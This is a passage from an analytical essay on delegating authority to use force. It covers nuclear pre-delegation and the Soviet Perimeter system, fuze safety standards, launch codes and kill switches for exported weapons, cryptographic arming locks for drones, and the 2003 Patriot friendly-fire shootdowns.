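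The best-known part of the story, that three officers had to agree and Arkhipov refused, has weaker evidence behind it than Savitsky's call for the torpedo. Peace News treats the three-man requirement as fact. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) claims that two approvals normally sufficed, and that a third was needed only because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. Orlov recalled a consultation but mentioned no vote or veto, and in Ketov's version Arkhipov simply calmed the captain down. None of these accounts quotes a written Soviet rule. A second person probably helped prevent a nuclear attack, but it is unproven that any procedure gave him the power to block it.

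If Ketov was right, Arkhipov was useful because he had seen the American signals that Savitsky missed. A second officer who had gone below with Savitsky might have agreed with him. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, stresses that Arkhipov was on that submarine by chance.

The instructions also left much to the captains' judgment. Arkhipov said that captains could use conventional weapons on orders from the Navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. Without such orders, a captain had to decide whether cannon shells landing beside the submarine counted as an armed attack.

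### Perimeter

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership, and loss of contact was part of its trigger. Blair (1993) describes an exercise on November 13, 1984, in which the Soviets tested it. According to most accounts, it entered service in 1985.

Perimeter's sensors looked for light, shaking and pressure from nuclear explosions. If they detected an attack, the system checked whether its link to the General Staff, the Soviet high command, still worked. If the link worked and no more signs of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, Perimeter shut down. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to the people on duty in a protected bunker, according to *Dead Hand System* on HFUnderground, a wiki for radio hobbyists. They could then launch special missiles that broadcast launch codes to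 the surviving nuclear missiles, as Beudot explains in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

Accounts differ on whether a person made the final launch decision under Perimeter. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch "automatically", while Beudot and HFUnderground describe duty officers in the bunker. If the latter two are right, Perimeter delegated the decision to a few relatively junior officers, and machines determined when the delegation took effect.

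### How authority moves down

Leaders delegate in advance the authority to fire nuclear weapons partly because they would have less warning of an attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* argued that the speed of missiles would reduce the time available to decide whether to strike. Leaders also delegate because a few warheads on a capital could kill everyone with the right to order a strike. Even if the leaders survived, unreliable communications could keep their orders from reaching the forces.

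They also make it more dangerous, since a commander who cannot ask for permission usually cannot get information either. Partly because he could not reach Moscow, Savitsky thought war might have begun. The Air Force memo argued against launching missiles that nobody could recall, because warning radars would probably pick up false targets, at least at first.

Discipline alone can't prevent a commander from firing in response to a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack that cuts off the leadership and a 1 in 200 chance of a false alarm that looks exactly the same. A commander who follows his instructions perfectly is then five times as likely to fire in response to a false alarm as to a real attack. If a separate check catches nine out of ten false alarms and never rejects a real attack, he becomes twice as likely to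 fire in response to a real attack as to a false alarm. Eisenhower's instructions required authentication of a nuclear attack on the United States for this reason, but it's hard to know how well that would have worked with communications down.

Loosely worded conditions add to the problem, because the person under fire decides what counts as a "major assault" or "armed attack." No American commander is known to have stretched these instructions to use a nuclear weapon, but war plans and arrangements for successors widened the authority on paper.

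Advance authority is also hard to withdraw. Kennedy and Johnson each kept it despite an adviser's serious doubts. Cancelling it would have meant accepting that retaliation might fail, while it was easy to put off dealing with the danger of keeping it. Secrecy also made withdrawal less likely, since few people knew enough to object.

### Arguments for and against delegation

The main argument for delegation is deterrence. If killing the president could prevent retaliation, an enemy might be tempted to try. Delegation also makes some defenses possible, because permission to shoot down a bomber could otherwise arrive after it has dropped its bombs. And it can reduce the pressure to launch early. Two Soviet veterans of the Perimeter program told Wired that it was meant partly to restrain their own side, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew that retaliation was assured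 could wait to see whether a warning was real.

An enemy cannot be deterred by an arrangement he has never heard of, though, and both governments hid theirs. Soviet planners may have guessed that American commanders had such authority, but Johnson publicly denied it. Secrecy is easier to reconcile with Perimeter's calming effect on Soviet leaders, because only they had to believe in the system.

Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians*, calls control "delegative" when civilian leaders leave officers free to act and "assertive" when they keep a close hold on the weapons. Delegation strengthens positive control but weakens negative control, and assertive control does the reverse. Time pressure pushes a state toward delegation, while distrust of its officers pushes it toward assertive control. Eisenhower fits this pattern well, since he trusted his top commanders not to overstep but did not want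 the authority to go any lower.

Blair put more weight on the system that officers work in. He saw vulnerable command posts and forces on high alert as parts of one problem, in which fear of losing the ability to respond leads to hasty decisions. For years he argued for taking missiles off high alert, which would give leaders more time and weaken the case for delegating launch authority. Critics worry that a force off alert is easier to destroy in a surprise attack.

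Coded locks such as permissive action links (PALs) are only a partial check on pre-delegated authority, because pre-delegation works after Washington is destroyed only if the commander can still get the code.

### Other forces with short engagement windows

Much of this applies to any force that must shoot within seconds or minutes, or that may lose its communications. The Patriot air defense system has an automatic mode, which lets it fire without a human decision on each target. This mode comes from the same pressure that led Eisenhower to make air defense his first exception. The same pressure is behind the interest in AI-initiated action in Pentagon doctrine.

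The deterrence argument for pre-delegation mostly doesn't apply to conventional forces. If a drone unit loses contact and fails to fire, it may lose a target or a position, but that does not invite a nuclear first strike. A wrongful shot also does far less harm than a nuclear one. However, conventional units use delegated authority constantly, so mistakes will happen and exceptions can become routine faster. But frequent use produces evidence about how well the conditions on that authority work, which nuclear pre-delegation has never done.

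Eisenhower's limits would still be useful. He restricted authority by type of target and by place, ended it when contact returned, and did not let his commanders pass it on. But he also sent a senior official to meet them and make sure they were of "one mind" on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. That was feasible with a handful of generals but would be much harder with thousands of drone operators, and software applies only the conditions its designers managed to specify.

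Making loss of contact the trigger for delegated authority is especially risky in conventional war because jamming is common. If a drone may choose its own targets whenever its link fails, an enemy can put it in that mode by jamming it, perhaps near civilians or beside another country's troops. Ending the authority when contact returns does not help while the jamming lasts. A safer rule would let the drone continue only against targets that a person approved before the link failed, and only within a fixed area and time. However, jamming would then protect any target that nobody had approved in advance.

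## Electronic arming locks on conventional munitions

An electronic lock in the arming circuit of a drone's weapon could restrict attacks to a fixed area and time, even when nobody is in contact with the drone. Conventional munitions already have simpler locks. Nearly every shell, bomb and missile carries a fuze, a device that controls when the main charge explodes, and military standards specify what must happen before a fuze can arm.

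### What a fuze checks

American designers follow the standard MIL-STD-1316. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a briefing from the Army's fuze office, reports that revision F, from August 2017, is current and that work on revision G has started. NATO issued the current version of its counterpart, STANAG 4187, in June 2022.

The American standard requires at least two independent safety features, each able on its own to prevent accidental arming. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one feature must respond to something that happens after the munition starts to move. In an artillery shell, for example, the shock of firing might release one feature and the shell's spin might release the other. A delay then keeps the fuze from arming until the shell is a safe distance from the crew.

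Fuze designers learned from accidents to require two separate conditions for arming. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, says that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and that warheads tended to go off unintentionally. The two-condition requirement came in with the fuzes of the Second World War. Today the accepted probability of a fuze arming too early is 1 in 1,000,000 before launch, 1 in 10,000 between launch and leaving the tube, and 1 in 1,000 between leaving the tube and reaching a safe distance.

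As with two approvers, a second safety feature helps much less if one fault can defeat both, so reviewers are strict about independence. Lalbahadur's *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (2018), a training quiz for designers, rejects a design in which the missile's guidance processor sends the fuze a signal that it has measured strong acceleration for eight seconds. One of the quiz's multiple-choice reasons is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself.

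None of these conditions depends on who gave the order. If an enemy captures a shell and fires it from a captured gun, the shell undergoes the same shock and spin, so its fuze arms normally. The standard also excludes nuclear weapons, as the scope of *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision, shows. Nuclear weapons have their own safety rules and, in many cases, a permissive action link.

A small drone lifts its munition gently, without the shock that a gun provides, so the operator may have to send an arming command by radio instead. New American guidance, JOTP-057, covers these remotely controlled fuzes, and NATO planned to ratify a counterpart in September 2026. The guidance is meant to produce fuzes that are safe and recoverable, but nothing in the Army briefing indicates that a fuze must check who sent the command. The Pentagon is also concerned about speed, and in a July 2025 memo it told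 the weapons safety boards to answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days.

A drone that receives arming commands already has a radio and a processor, so checking the sender's identity would be a much smaller addition than it would be for a shell. But this check could not replace the physical safety features. Redington writes that Army reviewers can assume a software-controlled trigger fails 100% of the time, then see whether the other barriers keep the munition safe. Reviewers would give a cryptographic lock little credit for preventing accidents, although it would add a barrier against misuse.

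### Codes for shoulder-fired missiles

MANPADS are anti-aircraft missiles that one soldier can carry and fire, and a single stolen one can threaten an airliner. In the 1980s the United States gave Stinger MANPADS to Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet Union. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) puts the number at several hundred, while *Could New Technology Cut Risk of Giving Syrian Rebels Anti-Aircraft Missiles?* (Chalian, 2012) cites reports of about 2,300. After the Soviet withdrawal, the United States offered at least $100,000 for each missile but got back only a few dozen.

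Some of those Stingers reportedly had batteries designed to expire. Michael Pillsbury, then a Pentagon official, visited the factory in 1985 to ask whether the batteries could be made to go dead after two or three years. He told Chalian that the engineers could do anything given time but "nothing in 30 days".

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, later agreed to build launch controls into newly designed MANPADS as the technology became available. They added that the controls should not make the missiles less effective for legal users. By 2015, apparently no model had a secure launch control, according to Small Arms Survey.

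The condition about effectiveness is hard to meet because a Stinger's battery runs for only 45 seconds once activated. Operators train to activate the missile, track the target and fire within 10 seconds. A GPS receiver that has been switched off and holds no satellite data needs about 15 minutes to find its position. A receiver on standby would be quick enough, but it would need its own power supply, which someone would have to inspect and keep charged. A receiver can, however, read the time of day from a satellite signal in less than a millisecond, so the missile could enforce an expiry date far more easily than a boundary on a map.

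The lock could go in the interrogator, a unit on the operator's belt that sends a signal to an approaching aircraft to get a coded reply. Its codes already expire every few days, and the operator's headquarters loads new ones, so permission to fire could be renewed on the same schedule. But the missile works without the interrogator, and manufacturers would have to redesign the trigger unit to change that.

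The Daily Beast describes a version that comes closer to requiring a second person's consent. The operator enters a request code, and a higher authority sends back a response code that enables the missile for a set period. Because the operator has only ten seconds to fire, he would have to get the code well before any aircraft appeared. A simple PIN needs no distant approver, but people lose PINs and pass them on (Fortune, 2016).

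Vincent Tedesco, a retired colonel who had commanded Stinger units, doubted that any of this would last. "Whatever you can modify, another guy can reverse engineer and unmodify," he told Chalian. Some evidence supports him, since militants have revived old missiles by connecting an improvised power supply, which would also defeat an expiring battery. Small Arms Survey offers a partial answer. Someone could wire around a lock that gives a simple yes or no, so the launch code could instead carry information the missile needs to fly, such as the data that maps its control surfaces, and bypassing the lock would leave the missile unable to steer.

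Designers would also have to decide what happens after several wrong codes. Having the missile destroy itself would stop a thief from trying more codes, but a soldier who mistyped under fire would lose the missile too.

### Zittrain's kill switch

In the summer of 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American equipment supplied to three Iraqi divisions. It paraded the weapons, then used them to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that suppliers should consider a way to disable such weapons remotely.

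One simple proposal is a weapon with an expiry date. Satellites would routinely send a coded renewal unless the weapon had been stolen. Slashdot's summary, *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, suggests a new code about every six months, digitally signed by the country that owns the weapon. Crews lose ordinary keys in battle, which is why tanks start without one. Renewal codes avoid this problem, and they don't delay the first shot because renewal happens long before.

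However, an expiry date alone would have done little at Mosul. If the renewal dates of the captured tanks had been spread evenly over six months, the average tank would have had three months left, and the Islamic State used its new weapons within the same summer. Disabling the weapons sooner would have required much more frequent renewals or an immediate shutoff signal. More frequent renewals would disarm the rightful owner sooner if the satellite link failed, and an enemy might forge a shutoff signal.

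Zittrain acknowledged that a switch might fail or, worse, be hacked by an enemy. He also thought switches could encourage governments to send more weapons abroad, leaving everyone worse off if the switches proved easy to defeat. Asked in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* what infrastructure the idea would need, he pointed to drones that already depend on links to a base thousands of miles away. Tanks have no such link unless someone adds one.

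He listed three parties that might control the switch: the army that received the weapons, the government that supplied them, and the United Nations Security Council. The Council would rarely use the switch, since any permanent member could veto it, but he thought its members might agree to use it against a group such as the Islamic State.

### Limits built into exported launchers

A supplier can also restrict a weapon before delivery, without using codes. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 186 miles. The rockets Washington supplied had a range of about 43 miles. American officials called the change a precaution against a wider war, and some worried that Ukraine would break its promise not to strike Russian territory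 with American weapons, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

The reported change blocks a type of missile but does not restrict targets by location. A modified launcher near the border could still fire its ordinary rockets into Russia. The War Zone speculated that software might also block launches at coordinates inside Russia, but the Pentagon would not discuss how it had configured the launchers.

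Such a limit is crude, but it needs no radio link, so an enemy cannot jam it. It also prevented Ukraine from using the launchers to fire ATACMS missiles it might have obtained from one of the several other countries that owned them. But such a limit lasts only as long as the policy behind it. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS missiles in October 2023, after the US government changed its policy. Either someone had reversed the changes to the launchers, or Ukraine used launchers from other countries.

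### How a signed order would work

Cryptography allows something more precise. The general design, in outline, has five steps.

1. The manufacturer gives each weapon its own secret key. Someone who extracts the key from a captured drone learns nothing that would unlock the next one.
2. Headquarters writes an order that names the weapon, the area where it may attack, and the times when its permission begins and ends.
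3. Officers who hold signing keys approve the order by adding digital signatures. A signature is a number computed from both the order and the officer's private key. The weapon can check it using a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one, and any change to the order makes it invalid. The weapon requires signatures from *k* of the *n* officers, for example two of three.
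4. The weapon compares the order with its own clock and position, and arms only within the limits.
5. Without a valid order, the weapon stays inert.

Headquarters can encrypt the order's necessary flight data with the weapon's own key, as Small Arms Survey suggested for missiles. A thief could not use the public keys stored in the weapon to sign an order, because those keys can only check signatures.

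The position check is the least reliable step. An enemy who fakes GPS signals might cause a drone to miscalculate whether it is inside its permitted area. The clock is harder to falsify if it runs on its own battery, though the battery is one more component to maintain.

If the computer that chooses targets also checks the order, one software fault or intrusion could compromise both functions. The fuze rules avoid this problem by requiring a fuze to sense its launch independently of the guidance system. An arming lock could likewise sit on a separate chip that the targeting software can't alter.

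### Key holders and jamming

The choice of *k*, the number of signatures required, and *n*, the number of key holders, trades positive control (authorized attacks can go ahead) against negative control (unauthorized attacks cannot). Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three key holders, that an officer requesting an attack can reach each of them 90% of the time, and that a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining any one key, all independently. If all three must sign, the request succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, and the thief has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of obtaining enough keys. If any two are enough, the request succeeds 97% of the time, but the thief's chance rises to about 300 in 1,000,000.

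| Signatures required | Order can be signed | Thief obtains enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signatures looks like the best choice here. Requiring the third would block roughly one valid order in four and guard against a theft that was already very unlikely. But these figures assume that the officers are independent. If all three sit in one headquarters behind one radio relay, and the relay is down 10% of the time, orders can be signed at most 90% of the time under any rule. A thief who gets into that building may also steal all three keys.

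Designers must also choose when the weapon checks for permission. Suppose jamming leaves a drone's link working only 60% of the time. If the lock asks for a signed order just before impact, 40% of valid attacks fail. If a crew loads the order by cable before takeoff, no attacks fail because of jamming, but nobody can withdraw permission during the flight. The drone can still enforce time and area limits by itself, but it won't receive news of a ceasefire or of a column of refugees reaching the target.

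A lock that needs fresh permission before impact can block many valid attacks to prevent a few wrongful ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attacks should be called off after launch, that the officers know which ones, and that jamming blocks 40 percent of signals. The lock stops all 10, but it also stops 396 of the 990 valid attacks. An abort signal, which lets the attack proceed if nothing arrives, stops about 6 of the 10 and no valid attacks. The lock therefore blocks 396 valid attacks to stop about 4 more wrongful ones. That could be worth it for a weapon that might kill hundreds of people by mistake, but hardly for a small drone hunting trucks.

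Having the drone request approval several times during its flight helps if the jamming is intermittent. With three independent attempts, at least one gets through 94% of the time. But jamming is usually worst near the target, where the defenders are, and an approval obtained 10 minutes earlier may be out of date when the drone arrives.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an autonomous weapon lose its authority to use force when it loses contact. Its scheme would register each AI system, including autonomous weapons, under an identified legal person and attach machine-readable legal terms that computers check whenever the system acts. A military mission plan would become a set of such terms, with its limits loaded before launch, and the weapon could use force only if the checks of every designated officer allowed it. With the invented figures above,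 the lost-contact rule would give up the same 40% of attacks as the late lock. The design has not been implemented, and the paper lists a formal specification, a threat model and testing among its open questions.

### Is it worth locking a cheap drone?

Locks make the most sense for weapons that are few, expensive and dangerous if stolen. A $50 lock, for example, would add 0.05% to the price of a $100,000 missile but 10% to the price of a $500 drone. The drone is also less useful to steal, because an enemy can usually buy the parts.

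Managing the keys would take more work than building the locks. If loading an order takes one minute, a brigade that flies 3,000 drones a month would spend 50 hours on it, which seems tolerable. But if an enemy stole enough signing keys to approve orders, the army would have to replace the public keys in every drone in storage. At three minutes each, 20,000 drones would take 1,000 hours. Until then, the army would have to stop using drones that still accepted the old keys or risk the enemy unlocking any it captured.

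A lock also gives hackers a new target. Someone who breaks it might unlock stolen weapons, but could do more damage by locking an army's own weapons on the morning of an attack. A system with no remote off command is safer in this respect, because the enemy would have to block renewals until existing permissions ran out. Longer permissions make that harder, but they also give thieves more time to use stolen weapons.

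The case for locks is stronger when the concern is a launch that nobody ordered. A crew could not fire a locked weapon without enough key holders. Software could not launch a locked drone on its own either, provided that it cannot sign its own orders. Signed limits would also restrict a drone to the area and hours that officers approved, which matters more as drones increasingly search for targets on their own.

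Electronic arming locks do not restrain the people who hold the keys. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a government that wanted to prove its restraint to others would need a way to show that it was not building replacement weapons without the locks.

### Who holds the off switch

What a lock on an exported weapon protects against depends on who holds the keys. If the buyer holds them all, the lock protects against theft from the buyer's stores but cannot stop the buyer from misusing the weapon. If the supplier holds a key that the buyer needs, control is dual-key, as it was with Britain's Thor missiles. With a remote lock, however, the supplier could refuse authorization from its own capital, perhaps without explanation.

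According to a Slashdot summary, Margaret Thatcher reportedly obtained codes from France during the 1982 Falklands War to disable the Exocet missiles France had sold to Argentina. The story may not be true, but a buyer might not want to risk giving a seller that kind of leverage.

The dispute over the F-35, an American fighter that many allied air forces fly, shows how strongly buyers feel about the possibility that a supplier could disable their weapons. In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and politicians and commentators in Europe began asking whether Washington could switch off their aircraft. The Pentagon's F-35 program office said there was no kill switch. The argument continued because operators rely on the United States for software updates, data about enemy radars and spare parts. Portugal's defense minister cited the unpredictability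 of American policy as a reason to reconsider buying the aircraft.

If the denial is accurate, Washington could still make the aircraft less useful, but only gradually and in plain view, whereas a real switch would work immediately. AI companies have a comparable power over models that run on their own servers. Zittrain accepted that many buyers would go elsewhere if the supplier kept the switch, though some might find no other willing seller. Small Arms Survey expected importers to worry about time and location limits too, and asked whether the equipment for renewing permission would come with the weapons. Supplying it would reassure the buyer, but a thief might then steal it along with the missiles.

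### The wrong target

A lock does not protect against mistaken identity, because officers who believe a target is hostile will sign the order. Area and time limits help a little, since a weapon that can arm only inside one valley cannot hit the wrong village in the next valley.

The Stinger's interrogator illustrates the difference between an authorized shot and a correct one. It sounds a tone when it identifies a friendly aircraft, but the operator can still fire. A lock in the interrogator would prevent a thief without current codes from firing the missile, but it would not stop an authorized soldier from firing at a friendly aircraft after mishearing or disbelieving the tone.

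## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews firing Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Dallas television station, reports that the F/A-18's pilot was the only US Navy pilot lost in combat there. Coded locks would not have prevented these incidents, because everyone involved was an authorized user.

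The shootdowns are a useful test of requiring a second consent, because commanders added a similar requirement after the first shootdown, and it failed less than two weeks later.

### How a Patriot battery decided to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the radar display. When the radar detects an object, a computer classifies it, largely by how it flies. The categories include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crew then adds what it knows from other sources and applies the rules of engagement.

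The Patriot computer identifies targets partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that aircraft answer automatically. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and there was also an encrypted version called Mode 4. A friendly aircraft may not reply because its equipment has failed, but the computer treated a missing reply as one sign of an enemy missile.

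Patriot has two operating modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Launchers also have their own setting, and a launcher on standby cannot fire in either mode.

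Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters, where a tactical director coordinates them and can tell them to hold fire or get ready. Above the battalion, an Air Force-led center controlled air defense for the whole war. But a crew could defend itself against an anti-radiation missile without permission from either level.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been at that altitude, and a high risk of error might have been tolerable in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded airspace. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode.

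Crews abandoned that guidance during the 1991 Gulf War, when they switched to automatic mode to intercept Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident. It kept using automatic mode while cutting the training and experience of its crews, and his 1992 paper warning of the dangers had no effect.

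### The Tornado, March 23

The Tornado was the second of a pair flying home from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. It gives this sequence:

1. Before engine start, the ground crew tested the aircraft's Mode 4 IFF, and it worked. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query after that.
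2. On the way back, the navigator checked that the IFF switches were in the right position. The board's most likely explanation for the silence was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.
3. The pilot began his descent toward the base. The descent fitted the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.
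4. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, at 2:48 a.m. local time.

The board describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning cut off from its usual communications links, and does not describe how much the computer did by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 IFF codes, and the board thought the poor connection might be the reason. But Mode 1 might not have helped if a power failure had disabled all the aircraft's IFF equipment.

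The crew did not need approval from anyone outside the control station to fire. The board says the crew launched the missile, so a person seems to have made the final decision, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew had accepted the computer's classification.

British and American investigators emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military news service DVIDS, reports that US Central Command blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it faulted the rules themselves. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early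 and trust the system, and had little practice at recognizing false alarms. The planners of the return routes had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### The F-16, March 24

On March 24 an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him. He assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The AI Incident Database, an online collection of failures involving automated systems, quotes Robert Riggs, the Dallas reporter, who was with the Patriot battery when the missile hit. He saw a white flash, and the people around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

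The Patriot crew did not fire at the F-16, so the only decision to shoot was the pilot's. Much less is public about this incident than about the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, set up a task force on Patriot's performance in the war. The task force's full report is secret, and its published summary says only that the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had been tracking the fighter by mistake. Neither published account says how long the pilot waited or whether he asked anyone to check where the friendly batteries were.

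### The F/A-18, April 2

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders told the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode in case of a ballistic missile attack, but no launcher would fire until someone switched it back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk on the night of April 2. A user-contributed Aviation Safety Network record, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, puts the shootdown near Karbala at 12:45 a.m. local time on April 3. No public source gives a minute-by-minute account, but Hawley describes the order of events.

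The system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. It found no ballistic missile and hit White's aircraft.

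If this is right, the director gave the second consent without realizing it. The standby setting was the only thing keeping the missiles from launching, and the director's order to prepare removed it.

The official findings fit this account only in part. In December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, US Central Command released a summary of its investigation. According to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, it concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the summary also said soldiers had violated launch procedures, but did not specify which ones or explain the misidentification.

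The public findings do not mention the order to ready the launchers, so that part depends on Hawley's account. He was well placed to know, because the Army asked his laboratory to study what had gone wrong with Patriot, but he was writing 14 years later. The order makes sense if everyone believed a missile was coming, and an accidental launch could be one of the unexplained violations of procedure. His account is probably correct, but I would not treat it as established.

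The two versions differ more seriously over what the track on the screen represented. In Central Command's version, the operators misread a real aircraft. In Hawley's, they saw a missile where there was nothing, and White happened to be close enough for the interceptor to home in on his aircraft. An IFF query works poorly against a false track because no aircraft is there to answer it.

An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. The board thought he had enough evidence by then to abort it. Hawley called the finding hindsight and said the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

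### Why the crews believed the screen

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and about 60 Patriot fire units were in the area. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. That is an upper limit, but the Defense Science Board's task force also put the number in the millions. With 2.5 million chances, two shootdowns would be less than one error per million.

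The risk to friendly aircraft looks much higher when measured per engagement. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. Crews that had watched thousands of flights pass without a false alarm had good reason to trust the computer, but that record did not show how reliable its few alarms were. The task force blamed the operating protocol, which was largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile that a Patriot engaged.

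The task force found two other shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the members said they were puzzled that the Pentagon had never found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar aircraft also had no reliable way to compare what they were tracking. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its link to the battalion was weak.

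Boredom made matters worse. When the head of the Army's air-defense center asked for help in 2004, he described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that almost never requires intervention. They lose the habit of checking it and, because they no longer do the work by hand, the skill to take over. Laboratory studies have found a similar tendency to defer to automated advice.

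Training might have helped, but the Army's was short and consisted mostly of fixed drills. It aimed to certify crews quickly so they could join the rotation, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" over such systems. Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, which means something different from positive control of nuclear weapons. In practice, Hawley says, it was often enough to have someone sitting at the console. He considers a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be effectively fully automated.

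### Would a second person have refused?

A second soldier in the same control station would probably have agreed to fire on the Tornado, because he would have had the same training and seen the same symbol with no IFF reply. Someone at battalion headquarters had a better chance of recognizing the aircraft as friendly, because the British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would likely have helped the crew to do so despite the broken IFF. But the crew would have had to describe the target over the radio, through another battery, and get an answer within a minute.

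Even an unanswered request might have saved the aircraft if the crew had held fire while waiting, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A mandatory pause might therefore have worked as well as a second officer. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, though, the battery could have lost its radar and perhaps some of its crew because of the pause. That risk was hard to judge at the time, but the board's criticism of the computer's criteria suggests that it was lower than the crew had learned to assume.

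An air controller with an up-to-date map of the Patriot batteries could have told the F-16 pilot not to shoot. The pilot might not have waited for an answer, though, because he thought an enemy missile might be on its way to him.

Crews at two batteries and a command center had already mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Another approver using Patriot data would have added little because, as in the earlier arithmetic, the same false data can mislead every approver at once. A different kind of radar, on a ship or an aircraft, might have shown no missile, but the links for comparing the two did not exist. A command to fire, separate from the command to get ready, would have given the tactical director one more chance to doubt the track, but he believed a missile was coming and might well have given that order too.

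An outsider stopped at least one Patriot shot. Crews had been seeing false missile tracks, and The Register (2004) quotes an account of one such case in which a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" He could help because he knew something the crew did not, and he was lucky to arrive in time.

The value of a better-informed approver depends on the number of real missiles. Suppose, with invented rates, that he recognizes a friendly aircraft 80% of the time and wrongly holds fire on 5% of real missiles. In the 11 engagements in Iraq, which involved nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, he would have saved 1.6 aircraft on average and let through about half a missile. In a war with 90 real missiles and two misidentified aircraft, he would still save 1.6 aircraft on average but let through 4.5 missiles. The fear in 2003 was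 that some of the missiles fired in Iraq carried chemical warheads.

This also assumes that he always answers in time. If half of his answers came too late and the battery could not fire without one, nearly five of the nine real missiles in Iraq would have got through.

### The fixes and their cost

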